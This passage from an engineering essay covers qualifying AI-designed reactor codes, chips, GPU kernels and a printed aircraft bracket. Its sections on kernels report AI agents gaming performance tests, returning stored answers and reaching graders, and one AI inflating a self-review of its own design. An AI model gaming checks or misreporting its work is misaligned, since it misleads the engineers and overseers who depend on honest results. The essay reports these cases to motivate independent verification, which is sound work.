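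That is a serious obstacle for an AI system that controls equipment, because safety analysts need failure probabilities for such systems. It matters less for a model that only calculates, because engineers do not assign a failure probability to an ordinary core code either. They measure the code's errors and set a tolerance limit, and they can do the same for a learned model with fixed settings. But that limit applies only to cases like those in the test data, and a search program may propose a design unlike them. Participants in an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project suggested tight boundaries to keep an AI application within the conditions it was trained on, according to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*.

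#### The working group and what followed

An NRC working group compared nine ways to fill the gaps, and Dennis (2025) reported its conclusions that September in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*. The group preferred new guidance, such as technical reports, staff guides or a general regulatory guide on AI. It least favoured writing new regulations, revising the old guides one by one, relying on industry standards, or changing nothing. It recommended that each technical area choose the form of guidance that suits it, starting with the uses closest to deployment.

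This approach lets the NRC learn from real applications before it sets any requirements, but early applicants have to guess what to submit. Dennis acknowledged that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it hard to tell whether an application is complete, and recommended meeting early and sharing draft reports.

*What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a mock review that the NRC and two national laboratories held to find out what a real one would involve. Argonne prepared a safety application for a system that detects faults in equipment for purifying liquid sodium, and Sandia reviewed the application. The reviewers asked how the developers had divided the data for training and testing, how accuracy varied with each input, what happened when a sensor was removed, and how operators would know that the system needed recalibration.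 They also noted that the most accurate model may not make the safest system, and concluded that the required accuracy should depend on how an error would affect safety.

Most of these questions would apply equally to a surrogate or a learned correction. The team expected to publish its report in early 2026 and discussed a draft at an NRC symposium that March. The working group had planned a research information letter on the exercise, but NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) listed none as of late August.

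Later work has concentrated on monitoring equipment. In May 2026, the NRC was developing a possible framework for evaluating machine learning that monitors passive components (Iyengar 2026, *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*). An NRC report from February explores matching the depth of review to the importance of the equipment, what the monitoring does, the consequences of a failure, and how proven the technology is. A developer who wants approval for a learned core code would therefore probably have to use the ordinary topical report process and work out with the NRC staff what evidence they would accept.

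## What changes when the designer is an AI system

Engineers can leave a program that searches for core designs largely unreviewed because it rearranges familiar fuel and can't alter the code they use to evaluate its patterns. Other people produce the evidence supporting that code, and a plant needs only one new core every year or two. An AI system that designs parts, chips or programs may meet none of these conditions.

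### Designs with no validation data

Engineers can check whether a core is inside a code's approved range using a short list of numbers and materials, such as enrichment, burnup and cladding. Many other artifacts have no such list. Suppose an AI system proposes a 3D-printed bracket with thin, curved struts in a new alloy. A stress code may solve its equations correctly for that shape, but engineers also need to know how quickly the struts crack under repeated loading. If nobody has measured this, engineers can't tell how large the code's errors are and have no basis for a safety factor.

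*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes a more familiar kind of design, a small processor that uses RISC-V, an open set of instructions that many existing chips also use. An AI agent from the company Verkor, also called Design Conductor, produced the processor's complete layout in 12 hours from a 219-word list of requirements.

The agent wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, then wrote each module and its tests. It also ran whole programs on the simulated processor and compared the results with those from Spike, an existing RISC-V simulator. This comparison exposed a fault in which the processor, after a jump to another part of a program, still carried out an instruction that it should have discarded under the agent's own proposal.

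Spike served much the same purpose as a higher-order code in core design, but it checks only what each instruction does, not how fast the circuit can run. The calculated clock rate of 1.48 GHz, short of the 1.6 GHz target, is based on ASAP7, an academic model of a manufacturing process that no factory uses. Krishna and colleagues do not report making a chip, so no measurement supports the calculated rate.

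One line of the project's requirements limited the average number of clock cycles per instruction to 1.5. Without that line, the agent sometimes produced a processor that was significantly slower at handling branches in a program.

Success with a well-known type of processor is weak evidence about unfamiliar designs. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that others in the industry have suggested the underlying AI models may have seen open RISC-V designs during training. The team's next demonstration was a less standard chip, an accelerator for running AI models, which the agent designed in 80 hours.

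Where prototypes are cheap to build, engineers can collect new validation data as they design. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote a processor design and its verification, then tested versions on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to behave like another circuit. The record for the agents that carried out the tasks lists 115 simulations, 40 FPGA implementations and four runs on a physical board. Reactor core designers can't build a series of trial reactors in this way. Because an FPGA differs from the final chip in speed and power use, engineers would still need to measure those separately.

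### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

When the design is a program, it runs during its own test and may be able to interfere with the test. A case from February 2025 involved kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor. Engineers usually write them in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to run, but few people have the skills to write them.

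The Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to translate operations from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into CUDA kernels and then make them faster. The company claimed that it translated more than 90% of operations successfully, that its kernels ran faster than PyTorch's own versions about 75% of the time, and that some were 10 to 100 times faster.

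A Twitter user who examined some of the kernels found that part of this speed was bogus, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). The system had found a memory flaw in the testing code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reported on February 24 that Sakana had admitted this in a statement.

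That September, the company's researchers published a revised study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a new version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public test set, and the average speedup was 3.13 times. When they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws, it fell to 1.49 times, so more than three-quarters of the apparent improvement disappeared. Some kernels had shown fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

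KernelBench tested each kernel on only one input configuration. The revised study's new testing code uses several input sizes and starting values and measures running time in more than one way. In these tests, the best kernels were up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch. Some lost part of their advantage on input sizes the system had not optimized them for.

Other researchers later screened the fastest kernels in Sakana's public archive for 59 tasks and accepted a kernel for 52 of them (*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents*, 2026). By Sakana's own timings, the accepted kernels were on average 1.13 times as fast as PyTorch. The original system produced some real improvements, but they were far smaller than the headline figures.

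### Gaming the test in 2026

Better models have not removed the problem. In the 2026 study, three OpenAI models also worked on the same 59 tasks, with 40 attempts per task. In one set-up, the strongest model, GPT-5.2, appeared to make the kernels 5.34 times faster on average. After the researchers removed attempts that gamed the test or only called existing library functions, the average speedup was 2.85 times.

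A processor can perform only so many operations and move only so much data per second, which sets a minimum time for each task. One of the researchers' checks rejected any kernel that was more than 10% faster than this minimum. It caught few cases, because most of the gaming did not produce such extreme speeds. An AI reviewer that compared each kernel with a description of the required work caught many more, so the counts depend partly on that reviewer's judgement.

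The stronger models gamed the test more often. The reviewer flagged GPT-5.2 between 104 and 139 times per set-up for returning a fixed or stored answer. The weaker models rarely did this. Once an agent had found a shortcut, its later attempts tended to keep it.

The researchers also tried telling GPT-5-mini not to game the test. Cases fell from 9 to 1 and from 35 to 19 in two set-ups, but rose from 3 to 11 and from 50 to 95 in two others. The researchers ran each version of the instructions only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance. The results still give engineers no reason to rely on an instruction instead of a check.

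Exploit rates also vary widely between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploits in 0% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A model with no exploits on one set of tasks may still have some on another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining different kinds of gaming into one rate, because exploiting visible test cases and manipulating the test environment are different problems. Agents have sometimes gained access to the systems that grade them, as one did in an early version of the tasks in *Incident-Arena* (2026).

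#### When a shortcut is legitimate

An implausible speedup is not proof of cheating. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote three kernels without human review of the code. In early runs on one kernel, the reported speedup sometimes exceeded 1,000 times because the tests kept reusing the same input and the kernel returned its stored first answer. The agents could change only the kernel, not the tests, data or reference program. In a contest's official evaluation, the final version was 1.71 times as fast as an established library's kernel.

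Another of the team's final kernels was also about 1,100 times faster than PyTorch, apparently for a good reason. It picks the 2,048 highest-scoring items from a list. If the list has 2,048 items or fewer, as it did in 69 of the 128 test cases, the kernel returns them all without calculating any scores.

Skipping the scores gives the right answer for every short list, whereas the stored answer was right only because the test repeated the same input. To tell the two apart, a reviewer has to know the full range of inputs the kernel is meant to handle. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) proposes stating that range formally and testing kernels on input sizes within it that the designer has not seen. The stated range resembles a range of applicability, but it applies to the artifact rather than to the evaluation code.

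### One misunderstanding in the design, the tests and the safety argument

Protecting the testing code doesn't help if the tests are wrong. Suppose a valve must close within five seconds of an alarm, and an AI system takes this to mean five seconds after an operator acknowledges the alarm. If the AI system writes the control program, the tests and the safety argument, all three may contain the same mistake. The program would then pass the tests, and the safety argument would include the result as evidence.

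Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured part of this effect. They had five language models write programs for tasks from three public collections, kept faulty programs that gave wrong answers without crashing, and then asked the models to write tests. Tests that a model wrote after producing the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote independently of the code. Asking the model to reason step by step made no apparent difference. Both rates are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to detect, so the gap between them is more informative than either rate alone.

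Having a separate AI system check the work can help even when the designer has understood the task. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, inserted 46 faults into three small software services. An AI verifier that did not share the builder's conversation or see its tests detected significantly more of the faults than the builder's own tests did. It also exposed ambiguities in the specification, but in rare cases it treated the wrong behaviour as correct.

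Using a verifier from another AI company did not improve detection. However, the builder's original programs were correct, so there was no shared misreading for a different model to find. The result shows that a designer's tests can be incomplete, but not whether a different model would be better at catching a misunderstanding. The voting experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that using a different model could help somewhat. But they also found that programs failing on different inputs often had the same underlying fault, so a set of programs can look more diverse in testing than it is.

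*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that models found more faults when they derived the tests' expected answers from a plain-language description of the task, but were not reliable enough for people to stop checking those answers.

A written safety argument needs the same caution. In a document that resembles an engineer's review, Design Conductor assessed its own multiplier design. It wrote that the reviewer had worked "manually and painstakingly" through seven scenarios and found no critical issues. The comparison with Spike is much stronger evidence than this self-review, because a misreading of the RISC-V instructions would probably have produced a mismatch.

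### More designs than people can review

Reload engineers review only the chosen design, but that doesn't work when an organization wants to use most of what an AI system produces. Lange and colleagues estimate that each optimized kernel cost about $5 in model fees and took less than two hours. Sakana's archive contains about 30,000 kernels. At 15 minutes each, one engineer would need 7,500 hours to read them all, or about four years of full-time work.

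*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect at a software company that had set out to double its engineers' output with AI. The study analysed 196,212 code changes proposed by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

| Measure | Early in the period | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
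| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes. People commented on roughly two-thirds more changes than before because the total had tripled. But the share of changes with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed changes rose about ninefold.

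The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reversals do not capture all defects, incidents or maintenance problems, as He and colleagues caution. The company sells business software, where developers can often fix a fault after release. An unchanged reversal rate would be much less reassuring for a part whose failures are rare but severe.

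### What a machine can prove

Whether the designer is a person or an AI system matters much less when engineers can state a requirement exactly and have a machine check it. In Lean, a computer language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, a small, trusted part of the software checks every step, so a wrong proof should fail no matter who or what wrote it. An AI system can try thousands of proofs without making a false one more likely to pass, unless the checker has a bug. The optimizer's curse doesn't apply in the usual way, because there is no calculation error for the search to select.

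Equivalence checking applies the same idea to circuits. Suppose an AI system has redesigned a circuit *f* to make a faster version, *g*. For circuits without memory, the checker asks a solver to find an input *x* for which

*f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*)

A solver can prove that two circuits give the same output for every input. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 64 input bits, so it has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. A solver can rule out large groups of inputs at once, although multipliers are among the hardest circuits for it. Engineers can also use such methods on some programs, and Sion and April recommend formal verification instead of testing where a guarantee is critical and the code allows it.

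The statement still has to be the right one. Sion and April express the problem with four symbols: *R* is what people need, *S* is the written specification, *W* is the set of assumptions about the environment, and *P* is the program. A correct development requires two things:

- *P* satisfies *S*.
- If *S* and *W* both hold, then *R* holds.

A machine proof can establish the first. It can also help with the logic of the second, but it can't show that *R* captures what people need or that *W* is true. For example, the core design at Callaway assumed that no boron would build up on the fuel, and the buildup was discovered only during operation. A proof could do much of the verification of a core code, but engineers would still need measurements to validate it.

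One KernelBench task shows how an exact check can accept an unwanted result. The task called for a large matrix multiplication followed by several other operations, but because of an oversight, the later steps cancelled out and the answer was always zero. Models often exploited this by writing kernels that only filled the output with zeros. An equivalence check would accept such a kernel because its output matches the reference for all ordinary inputs. The mistake was in the task, and the 2026 kernel study removed it from its test set.

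### AI systems as checkers

Checking also takes less effort with AI, which could relieve some pressure on human reviewers. Lange and colleagues used language models to screen kernels before testing them on a graphics processor. The models judged different kinds of error with 73 to 82% accuracy on small sets of examples. That is too low for a final check, but the hardware test could still catch errors that the screening missed. Screening raised the share of tested kernels that were valid from 55–70% to 80–85%.

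AI reviewers can also find problems that people miss. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) cites trials at two computer science conferences in which 35.4% of theory-paper authors said an AI review had found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. A qualification team could use AI reviewers to look for missing limits, rebuild input files from drawings or propose cases that the designer did not test.

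Adding AI reviewers brings less variety than adding human reviewers. In the *Nature* study, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. A panel of three AI reviewers covered 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel had criticized, but matched only about 46% of the specific criticisms.

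## Qualifying an AI-designed part, step by step

Suppose an AI system designs a bracket that holds an actuator, the device that moves one of an airliner's control surfaces. The bracket is a web of thin, curved struts. A 3D printer builds it by melting layers of aluminium alloy powder with a laser. If the bracket breaks, nothing else carries the load. The bracket and its numbers are made up, but the aviation rules below are real.

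### The rules for a printed bracket

Limit load is the highest load engineers expect in service, and ultimate load is normally 1.5 times as high. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), an airliner's structure must carry limit load without harmful permanent deformation and ultimate load for three seconds without failing. *Proof of structure*, a section of the Code, allows engineers to show this by analysis only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure.

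The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how to apply this section in its own guide. The guide is not mandatory, but it describes an approach the agency accepts. The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014) sorts structures by how closely they resemble designs that engineers have already tested:

| Category | Compared with tested designs | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New | Significantly different shape, load paths or material | Analysis and new tests to limit and ultimate load |
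| Similar new | Comparable | Analysis, earlier tests and some additional tests |
| Derivative | Nearly identical | Analysis and earlier tests |

The bracket probably counts as new structure, because its struts carry the load along unfamiliar paths. The team would calculate its stresses with finite element analysis, which divides a part into many small pieces. For complex structures, the FAA considers this method reliable only when full-scale tests have validated it.

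Printing adds another difficulty because the metal's strength depends on the powder, the machine settings and the part's shape. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts printed parts into four classes, from A, for parts whose failure could directly affect safe flight, to D, for parts whose failure would have no effect. EASA's *Additive Manufacturing* (2025) sets policy only for classes C and D. One of several redundant brackets supporting a minor system might fall into those classes. The actuator bracket would be in class A, so the team would have to agree with the regulator on its evidence. EASA expects companies to work up to critical parts step by step, and a team new to AI-designed brackets has good reason to do the same.

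*Recommended Guidance for Certification of AM Components* (2025), from the Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade group, covers more critical parts. The FAA took part in the work but does not necessarily endorse the conclusions. For a spacecraft, the team would use NASA's *Additive Manufacturing Requirements for Spaceflight Systems* (2021) and a companion standard on equipment and facilities, which NASA (2026) revalidated in January.

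### Write the limits before the search

Before the AI system starts, the team lists every limit the bracket must meet. For example, stress at limit load must not exceed 250 megapascals (MPa) anywhere in the bracket, because higher stress might bend the metal permanently.

That figure has to allow for weak batches of metal. When a single member carries the load, eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values* requires a value that 99% of the material will exceed, with 95% confidence. Suppose 20 printed specimens start to yield at an average of 290 MPa, with a standard deviation of 12 MPa. In Iowa State University's *Standard Normal Cumulative Probabilities* (2015), a set of statistical tables, the one-sided factor *K* for this case is 3.295. The limit is then

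290 − 3.295 × 12 ≈ 250 MPa

If a second bracket could safely take over the load, the rule would require only 90% coverage, so *K* would be 1.926 and the limit about 267 MPa.

Twenty specimens would be very few for a real class A part. EASA notes that the industry has not yet standardized its statistics for small datasets. If the strengths did not follow a normal distribution, the team would need at least 299 specimens, and the lowest measured strength would be the limit.

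The limits also depend on the loads, which the AI system should not choose. EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads* requires flight measurements to validate the methods for calculating loads, unless those methods are already known to be reliable. Engineers must also account for any significant change in the loads caused by parts bending. A slim bracket may bend more than the one it replaces and shift load onto neighbouring parts, so the team needs a limit on bending as well as on stress.

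Other limits should cover repeated loading, vibration, corrosion and access for inspection. If the list covered only stress under a steady load, the search would tend to remove any metal that was there for another reason.

### Keep the final check out of the designer's reach

The AI system can use one copy of the stress code for its search, but it should have no access to the copy, input files or scripts used for the final check. It hands over only the shape of the bracket. Engineers store a fixed digital model of that shape, then divide it into elements and apply the loads themselves.

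This matters because the input file can change the calculated stress even when the bracket stays the same. Large elements average out the stress near a sharp corner, which makes the peak look lower. Treating the whole base as fixed, when only four bolts hold it, can also hide a stress peak. An AI system scored on low stress might find either shortcut, much as the coding agents described earlier found flaws in their tests.

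The team should also limit how many designs the AI system may submit for the final check. If the system can keep submitting until a design passes, the check becomes part of the search, and that design may pass because of an error in the check. Recording every submission lets a reviewer see how many designs failed before one passed.

### Restrict the search to the validated range

A material's design values apply only within the limits of the tests behind them. AIA gives operating temperature, machine settings and surface condition as examples of these limits. If the team has tested specimens 2 to 6 mm thick, printed at 45 to 90 degrees to the machine's base plate, the search program should not be able to propose a 1.5 mm strut or one at 30 degrees. Excluding such designs is safer than penalizing them, as it is with fuel above a code's approved enrichment.

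A 1.5 mm strut may have different properties from a thicker one because thin sections heat and cool differently during printing. A flaw that would be harmless in a thick strut could also take up much of a thin one, and inspectors may be unable to see it. A strut can be within the ranges for both thickness and angle but combine the smallest thickness with the shallowest angle, which nobody has tested. The team could add specimens for that combination or have the program flag it.

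The restriction will probably reduce the weight savings, which may be the main reason for using an AI system. But it could make the bracket similar enough to tested designs to need fewer new tests. If thinner struts look very promising, the team can test more specimens, extend the range and repeat the search, which is much easier for brackets than for reactor cores.

### Recalculate with a second code

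The first code predicts a peak stress of 230 MPa at limit load. A second group builds its own model from the stored shape and runs it in a different finite element program, which gives 233 MPa. The two results differ by about 1%, so a large error in one group's input file is unlikely.

Both groups still use the same loads and the same design values for the metal, and both assume that the printed bracket matches the digital model. AIA points out that conventional finite element analysis does not capture surface finish or the way metal degrades in service. If the design values also leave these out, the two codes can give nearly the same results and both be wrong.

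A hand calculation of the force in each strut would have less in common with the two programs. The FAA accepts standard formulas where the load paths are well defined and the engineer understands the formulas' limits. The load paths in a dense web of struts may not be well defined, which is a reason to prefer a simpler design even if it is slightly heavier.

### Apply the tolerance factor

The predicted stress is 8% below the limit. To find out whether that margin is enough, the team prints 20 different brackets of the same general type, loads each one, measures the strain near its most stressed point and calculates the stress from that strain. The brackets have to differ because 20 copies of one design would show how much printing varies but would show the code's error for only one design.

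Suppose the measured stresses equal the predictions on average, and the differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4%. For the 95/95 tolerance limit used for core codes, *K* is 2.396 for 20 tests. The calculation is

- factor = 1 + 2.396 × 0.04 = 1.096
- adjusted stress = 230 × 1.096 = 252 MPa

The bracket fails the check. It may well be strong enough, but 20 tests are too few to show it. With 100 tests and the same spread, *K* would be 1.927, the factor 1.077 and the adjusted stress 247.7 MPa, so the bracket would pass. If the code's errors really have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4%, the chance that the true stress exceeds 250 MPa is only about 1.5%.

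The team has several ways to respond:

| Tests | Predicted stress | Adjusted stress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 230 MPa | 252.0 MPa | Fail |
| 35 | 230 MPa | 249.9 MPa | Pass |
| 100 | 230 MPa | 247.7 MPa | Pass |
| 20 | 228 MPa | 249.9 MPa | Pass |

Redesigning the bracket for 228 MPa is probably the cheapest option. In a strut under simple tension, that takes about 0.9% more metal, whereas the other options require 15 or 80 more test brackets. Stopping at 35 tests would also be risky, because the bracket would fail if the standard deviation came out at 4.1%. The team should choose the number of tests in advance, because testing a few more brackets at a time and stopping at the first pass would give the bracket more chances to pass by luck.

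The 95/95 standard for the code's error comes from nuclear practice. The aviation rule of 99% coverage applies to the strength of the material, and the team has already used it to set the limit of 250 MPa. If the team also required 99% coverage of the code's errors, 20 tests would give an adjusted stress of 260 MPa. Even unlimited tests would give 251.4 MPa, still above the limit, so the team would need a different design or a more accurate code. The team should therefore choose the standard before it sees the results.

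### Include the optimizer's own choices in the tests

Some of the 20 brackets must be designs that the search selected. Because of the optimizer's curse, tests on ordinary brackets could show no bias even if the code consistently underestimated the stress in those designs.

The team could run the search ten times with different starting points or loads and test the ten winners alongside ten brackets picked at random from the designs the search considered. Each run should compare about as many designs as the real search, because the effect grows with the number of comparisons.

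Suppose the random brackets show no bias, but the winners' measured stresses are on average 3% higher than predicted. Both groups have a standard deviation of 4%. If the team pooled all 20 results, the adjusted stress would be about 256 MPa. Using only the winners, for which *K* is 2.911, it would be

230 × (1 + 0.03 + 2.911 × 0.04) = 264 MPa

The second figure is the right one for this bracket, because the bracket is also a winner. A significance test would be a poor way to decide whether to pool the groups, because with ten brackets in each, it would miss a true difference of 3 percentage points more than half the time. If the team can run only 20 tests, it may do better to test mostly winners.

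The team should then look for the cause. For example, the code might use elements that are too large where struts meet, and the search might favour designs with many such joints. After correcting the code, the team needs to repeat the search and test some of the new top designs, since the search may now select designs that score well because of a different error. If the team can't find the cause, it can keep the larger factor or exclude the shapes with the worst errors.

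### Test the finished bracket

The tests so far have checked the code, but the team also has to test the chosen bracket, using copies made on the production machine with the same powder and heat treatment as the production part. US design rules, in *14 C.F.R. Subpart D—Design and Construction*, require tests to establish the suitability of every questionable design detail. An unusual joint between several thin struts would likely count as one.

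Suppose the limit load is 10 kilonewtons (kN). Engineers record their predictions, apply 10 kN and check that the bracket returns to its original shape. They then apply the ultimate load, 15 kN, for three seconds. The second test is especially useful here because the metal yields before the load reaches 15 kN, and after that a simple calculation that assumes stress rises in proportion to load is no longer accurate.

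If the bracket survives but the strain at limit load is 12% higher than predicted, the team should still investigate. The FAA advises this for any mismatch between test and analysis, whether or not the part fails early. The error also exceeds the 9.6% allowance, so it raises doubts about other brackets that depend on the same factor.

#### Could tests replace the calculation?

The FAA also allows engineers to show strength by testing alone. For metal structure with a single load path, they can multiply the test loads by 1.15, in case the tested part is stronger than other copies. The bracket would then have to withstand 11.5 kN without harmful permanent deformation and 17.25 kN without breaking.

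Testing alone is attractive for an AI-designed part because it avoids errors from the stress code. AIA gives the example of a heat exchanger with internal fins that inspectors cannot reach. Engineers could test it at a higher pressure than it will meet in service. But the tests have to cover every critical combination of loads, and the result applies only to that design, so a team with 50 different AI-designed brackets would need 50 sets of tests. The FAA considers testing alone impractical in most cases, so most of the evidence for an aircraft's structure comes from analysis.

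A single strong pull also shows little about how cracks grow over thousands of flights, so the team needs repeated-load tests. AIA suggests printing a flaw into the most critical place on the part, at the smallest size inspectors can detect, and then testing the part.

### Control production and monitor the brackets in service

Every printed bracket is slightly different, so a successful test on a few copies does not guarantee the rest. For critical parts, AIA recommends testing specimens from every build until the process is stable, but warns that these specimens may not represent the part printed beside them. Some flaws, such as tiny cracks or places where the powder did not fully melt, are hard to detect with standard inspection methods. The team should therefore also cut up an occasional production bracket.

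Reactor operators can map a core's power every month, but engineers normally get no readings from a bracket in service, so they have to set inspection intervals from crack growth calculations and tests. They could inspect the most heavily used aircraft first and fit strain gauges to a few brackets to check the assumed loads.

Manufacturers must report certain failures, malfunctions and defects to the FAA under eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*. To act on a report, the team needs a record of the powder, machine, design version and stress code version used for each bracket. If a crack came from a bad batch of powder, 30 brackets might be affected, but an error in the stress code could affect every bracket the AI system designed with it.

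### Which practices carry over to chips and software

Engineers can predict the bracket's behaviour with a physical model and then measure it, as they can with a reactor core. This is only partly true of a chip and often untrue of software.

| Practice | Physical part | Chip | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the limits before the search | Transferable: engineers can list loads, strengths and lifetimes | Transferable: designers can specify function, speed and power | Transferable with changes: the specification must cover every input, including rare ones |
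| Keep the final check out of the designer's reach | Transferable: other people can run the analysis and tests | Transferable: other people can control the simulator and test programs | Transferable with changes: the program runs during its own test, so the test needs isolation |
| Restrict the search to the validated range | Transferable: tests define ranges for material, thickness and temperature | Transferable: circuit models cover a stated factory process, voltage and temperature | Transferable with changes: engineers can restrict inputs, but two similar inputs may give very different results |
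| Recalculate with a second code | Transferable: another stress code can expose errors in the first | Transferable: another simulator or an equivalence checker can do the same | Transferable with changes: a second program can help, but may share a misunderstanding of the task |
| Apply a tolerance factor | Transferable: errors in stress vary in size | Transferable with changes: it works for speed and power, but not for logic | Not transferable to logic: extra margin does not correct a wrong answer |
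| Test the finished artifact | Transferable with changes: engineers break sample copies and inspect the rest | Transferable with changes: factory tests find bad copies, but may miss a fault in the design | Not transferable as a startup test: a few measurements cannot represent the whole program |
| Monitor use and report errors | Transferable with changes: inspections replace continuous readings | Transferable with changes: wrong results may go unnoticed, and repair may require a new chip | Transferable: developers can record failures and distribute corrections |

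#### What replaces nuclear data

A reactor core code needs measured nuclear data because theory alone cannot supply accurate values. A sorting program doesn't need such data, because the rules of the programming language and the processor determine what it does. This can make software easier to verify, but physical measurements will not reveal that a specification describes the wrong behavior.

The specification therefore takes the place of the data and needs similar scrutiny. People who know the application can review the specification and work out the right answers for sample cases by hand. A trusted reference program can provide many more answers, as Spike did for the AI-designed processor. Records of real inputs can be used to check assumptions about how people will use the program.

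Software that controls a physical object is a partial exception. A car's braking program depends on how well tyres grip a wet road. Engineers can measure that grip and apply tolerance limits to that part of the problem.

#### What replaces a startup test

A startup test is informative because a few measurements, such as the boron concentration, depend on the state of the whole core. A program has no comparable measurement. It may handle a million inputs correctly and fail on the next because of one wrong condition in its code.

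Just as engineers can check the assembly numbers in a loaded core, they can check that they installed the right version of a program by comparing its checksum, a short value calculated from the program file, with the original's. Since all correct copies are identical, a match largely confirms that the copy is correct, but it does not show that the original works.

Engineers can test that by introducing the program in stages. It first runs alongside the existing system without controlling anything, and engineers investigate any disagreement between the two. A small group of users then relies on it, with the old system ready to take over.

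Staged use can support only modest claims about reliability. After *n* representative, independent runs without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one failure in 10,000 runs therefore takes about 30,000 successful runs, and showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on one machine. Each change to the program also weakens the earlier evidence. When a failure could kill people, engineers need a proof that the critical functions are correct, where they can get one, and a separate safeguard that works even if the program fails.
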